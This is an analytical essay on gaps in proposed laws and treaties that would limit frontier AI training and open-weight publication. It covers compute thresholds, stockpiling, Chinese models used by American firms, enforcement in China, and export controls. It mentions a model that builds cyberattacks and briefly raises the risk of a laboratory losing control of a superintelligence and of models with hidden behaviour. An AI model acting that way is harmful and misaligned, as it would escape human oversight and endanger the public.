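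The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill sorts models by the compute used in their "final training run". On a literal reading, a developer could get a model into a lower tier by doing most of the training in earlier runs and finishing with a small one. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B would fall into the lowest tier, because the fine-tuning would be its final run. The compute test would therefore have missed such derivatives, although the Center's 2023 criteria would have covered thousands of harmless derivatives of Llama 2, a much weaker model.

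Counting all the computation behind a model would close this gap, but students who fine-tune Llama for an afternoon would then need a licence too. A plan could combine the two counts by requiring a licence if the model's total exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the developer's own contribution exceeded, say, 10^23. That would cover the second company and exempt the student. Developers could still cooperate to avoid the requirement, but they would need at least a hundred separate contributions to add another 10^25 FLOP.

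Any such rule depends on knowing a model's history, which an anonymous uploader could hide or lie about. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) expects a shift towards smaller, decentralised open models that are easier to augment and to train without detection, which would make the problem worse. A government could then enforce the rule much more easily against companies, which have offices and reputations, than against a loose group of volunteers.

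### Stockpiling before a rule takes effect

Exempting existing models also gives developers a reason to hurry. A company that expected MIRI's agreement to come into force in six months could spend that time training the largest model it could afford. The ban in ControlAI's British bill would begin only three months after the bill became law, but companies would also have warning during the months Parliament took to pass it.

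MIRI anticipated this behaviour with chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to gather their chips in declared facilities, and would forbid them to hide chips or split up clusters during that time to escape the rule. It has no similar provision for models. In its early stages, the United States and China would warn each other about large training runs, which would make a rush visible but wouldn't stop it.

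The definition of an existing model widens the gap. MIRI's limit on further training applies to any AI created before the agreement enters into force, whether or not it has been published. A company could therefore keep a powerful model private, wait until the agreement had stopped all its competitors, and then publish the weights. Only Article I's general ban on advancing towards superintelligence might prevent this. The leading laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they have released, so they wouldn't need to rush.

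MIRI could close much of this gap and keep its main reason for the exemption, because that reason doesn't apply to a model that only its developer holds. The agreement could exempt open models that were public on the day negotiations began, and require approval before anyone published an older model that had remained private. Using that day as the cutoff would also remove the incentive to publish models hurriedly during the talks.

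People who feared a ban on downloads would save copies of models beforehand. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fits on a one-terabyte drive. A ban on possession, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, would make those copies illegal, but police would have to find them to enforce it.

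## Models published in countries outside the rules

If the United States stopped its own companies from training or publishing strong models, Americans could still download models from China, which produces the best open-weight models as of late 2026. Opponents of national limits argue that such limits would hold back only the countries that adopt them. This objection is strongest against a law that one country passes alone, and would be much weaker against a treaty that China had signed.

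### Chinese weights in American companies

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in the autumn. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a report on how such models spread through American business (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

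IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details from two of the companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had contracted with or paid a Chinese developer, so payments to those developers are a poor measure of how widely American companies use their models.

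The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called the two companies' telecoms equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it once, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system would take six months.

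The comparison is weaker in other respects. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will be sent to China. Beijing also can't switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. Airbnb would depend on China mainly for newer models, and the chairmen note that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

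The report's claims about hacking matter more for the plans. In September an American developer found that the newest model from Z.ai, which the chairmen call Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's combined measure put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October, so the chairmen may exaggerate how far it has narrowed.

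But the size of the gap is a poor measure of what a downloaded model can do. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their abilities and not only by how far they trail American ones. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

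### National laws first or a treaty first

ControlAI would start with national bans and add the international agreement later. It thinks each visible success would make the next one easier, and a parliament can act without waiting for the Chinese government. But the group works by informing the public and openly lobbying legislators, which it describes as working through democratic institutions. This approach has no obvious equivalent in China, so other governments would have to do most of the persuading there.

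ControlAI's 2025 briefs leave the same gap for foreign models as for older ones. A Chinese developer that trained its model in China would probably never have applied for an American licence. Read literally, the briefs would therefore require an American company such as Airbnb to get permission to build on a large new American model, but not on a Chinese one of the same size. This would give American companies another reason to choose Chinese weights. ControlAI could fix the gap by covering every model above the compute threshold, wherever it was trained.

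PauseAI also wants individual countries to act first, but thinks they would soon need a treaty. Scher and colleagues put the international agreement first because they expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months. Yusuf Mahmood gave a similar figure in April 2026, when he told a House committee that people generally put China about seven months behind.

Six months is the time China would need to reach the point where American companies stopped. The delay to superintelligence could be longer. Suppose superintelligence is Y years away at the present pace, Chinese companies are L years behind, and they progress at a fraction s of that pace once the Americans stop. If the Americans never resume, the pause delays superintelligence by

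(Y + L) / s − Y

With Y = 5, L = 0.5 and s = 1, the delay is six months. If Chinese progress slowed by a fifth (s = 0.8), the delay would be nearly two years.

The value of s depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. That supports the AI Futures Project's view that an American halt would slow China too, and it makes it harder to cite both Chinese copying and Chinese competition as reasons not to pause. The halt's effect on China might fade, though, because DeepSeek's papers describe methods of its own, and a Chinese company that took the lead would have good reason to invest in more.

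Even a two-year delay would fall far short of the decades MIRI thinks alignment may need. MIRI's proposed agreement therefore needs China from the start, and the two founding countries would offer others security and access to AI infrastructure to join. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states but didn't stop India, Pakistan and Israel from building weapons outside it. They consider even one such failure unacceptable when the technology is superintelligence.

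### Whether Chinese regulators could enforce the rules

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. The entry on China in Apart Research's 2025 red-teaming exercise argues that such a regulator could not work as intended in a one-party state.

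The regulator would face political pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies. The regulator might at first overlook a small under-reported training run, and eventually help a favoured laboratory hide a large one. China's existing AI regulators tend to enforce the rules in campaigns when the Party calls for them, and unevenly at other times.

Local officials in China win promotion by delivering growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed the local officials.

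Companies often have weak internal controls. The retailer Pinduoduo put malicious code in its shopping app to collect users' data and interfere with rivals, and nobody at the company had the power to stop it. An AI laboratory could similarly split a large project into parts that each fall below the compute threshold, pass an audit, and then combine the parts.

A country's interest in staying in a treaty could also change. China would lose a lot by leaving while it needs foreign chips, but less once it can make enough advanced chips itself. *A Narrow Path* doesn't address countries breaking their commitments until Phase 1, after the national rules are supposed to be in place.

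The essay leaves open the possibility of a treaty with China. It recommends copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators answer to Party-led ministries but international inspectors can check their work. It also suggests offering China chips, prestige and a large role in GUARD from the start, and says the United States and its AI companies may be a bigger obstacle than China.

ControlAI does not appear to have published a reply to this criticism. *A Narrow Path* partly answers it, since its international agency would check how each country enforced its licensing rules. But that agency would not exist until Phase 1, so the criticism still applies to Phase 0. The criticism is weaker against MIRI's plan, which relies on American inspectors at Chinese training sites.

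The essay is more persuasive about routine supervision than about Beijing's ability to stop something it is determined to stop. According to Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, China's state planner ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its completed purchase of the AI start-up Manus, worth about $2 billion. A government that can do that could probably also halt the country's few largest training runs, though this doesn't show that it wants to.

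### What Beijing has said and done

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping first encouraged open source and sharing, then said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wanted a recognised role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries. In the speech itself, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

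Xi's four points are more supportive of international rules than anything President Trump has said, but they don't include a halt or a limit on training. Xi's support for open source also conflicts with any plan to restrict publishing weights. Hogue-Spears sees little evidence that China intends to stop. He expects it to keep improving its models while limiting who can get them.

Talks between the US and China have produced modest results. The September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue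 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's path to an agreement, which also begins with communication and limited promises, but none of them restricts training.

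China's draft export controls give better evidence about open weights, because they would bind companies. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an API, website or app. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until final rules appear.

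*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state media, gives more detail on the draft. The indicators for a controlled model include training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than two trillion parameters and performance among the world's top ten. Open-source releases would receive automatic licences, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with their releases. The draft would forbid exporting models of any size trained on the state's most sensitive data.

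EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. But it exempts public technology, including GLM-5.3, although the ministry says it wants to prevent the misuse of AI that writes malicious software. The draft's compute threshold is ten times ControlAI's licensing threshold and applies only to exports, so a Chinese company could train a model of any size and use it at home. The draft is therefore weak evidence that Beijing wants a halt.

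The licensing system would still make a later restriction easy. Officials could stop granting licences automatically for models with strong hacking abilities, without writing a new law. In July they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing's hardest decision would be about open release, partly because open weights have been China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

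China might therefore accept a narrow agreement on publication sooner than a halt. Both governments worry about AI-assisted attacks on their infrastructure, and each could promise to test its companies' models for hacking ability before allowing release. They could add this to the joint standards for open weights that MIRI recommends. This promise would be fairly easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model. It would not restrict training, so it would do little about superintelligence.

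### Import and procurement bans

A government could also try to keep foreign models out. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the House chairmen make 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

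These measures would be useful for the chairmen's purpose. A power company shouldn't run a model that nobody has checked for hidden behaviour, and a list of components would help to find such a model. The same list would help a regulator enforce ControlAI's application licence, since even the model's publisher doesn't currently know who has built on it.

A procurement ban could not replace a treaty, however. It would apply to customers, most of whom obey the law, but would be unlikely to stop someone like the attacker in South Korea. It would also put little financial pressure on Chinese developers, who earn nothing when Airbnb or DoorDash downloads their models. A complete import ban would have the same weaknesses, and the government would have to search private computers to enforce it. Neither ban would affect what a laboratory in Beijing trained next, so neither would offer protection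 if that laboratory lost control of a superintelligence.

The chairmen's main alternative to Chinese weights is a national effort to build American open models that match China's on price and performance. This would reduce American dependence on China, but it would also put more capable weights into circulation, which supporters of restriction want to avoid. A government could pursue both aims only by setting a limit on how capable American open models may be, and Chinese competition would keep pushing that limit up.

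### If China stays out

ControlAI's national laws would still stop companies in the countries that passed them from building a superintelligence. An American law could gain six months to a few years because the leading companies are there, while a British law alone would gain very little time. Neither would stop Chinese companies from publishing stronger models, and strict licences for American open-weight developers could increase China's share of the market.

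**PauseAI's national pause** would have much the same effect while it lasted. The group's own reasoning suggests the pause would be short, because each new Chinese release would add to the pressure to resume.

MIRI's agreement could not begin as written without China, which is one of the two founding members of its council. A coalition of other countries could still deny China chips and chipmaking machines. According to AsiaOne, American chip controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. The agreement's last resort is attacking data centres, and attacking them in China would mean striking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues worry that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. An open Chinese project would make that much more tempting.

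The AI Futures Project's plan also depends on a deal between the two governments, though the rules it suggests for America alone would still apply without one. The conditional treaty could start with any countries willing to share audits, but a pause triggered by its members would not bind China.

**Sanders and Casar's bill** would do the most to restrict Chinese weights already in the United States, because its ban on possession applies no matter where the developer trained the model. If GLM-5.3 has a precursor characteristic, American companies would have to delete their copies.
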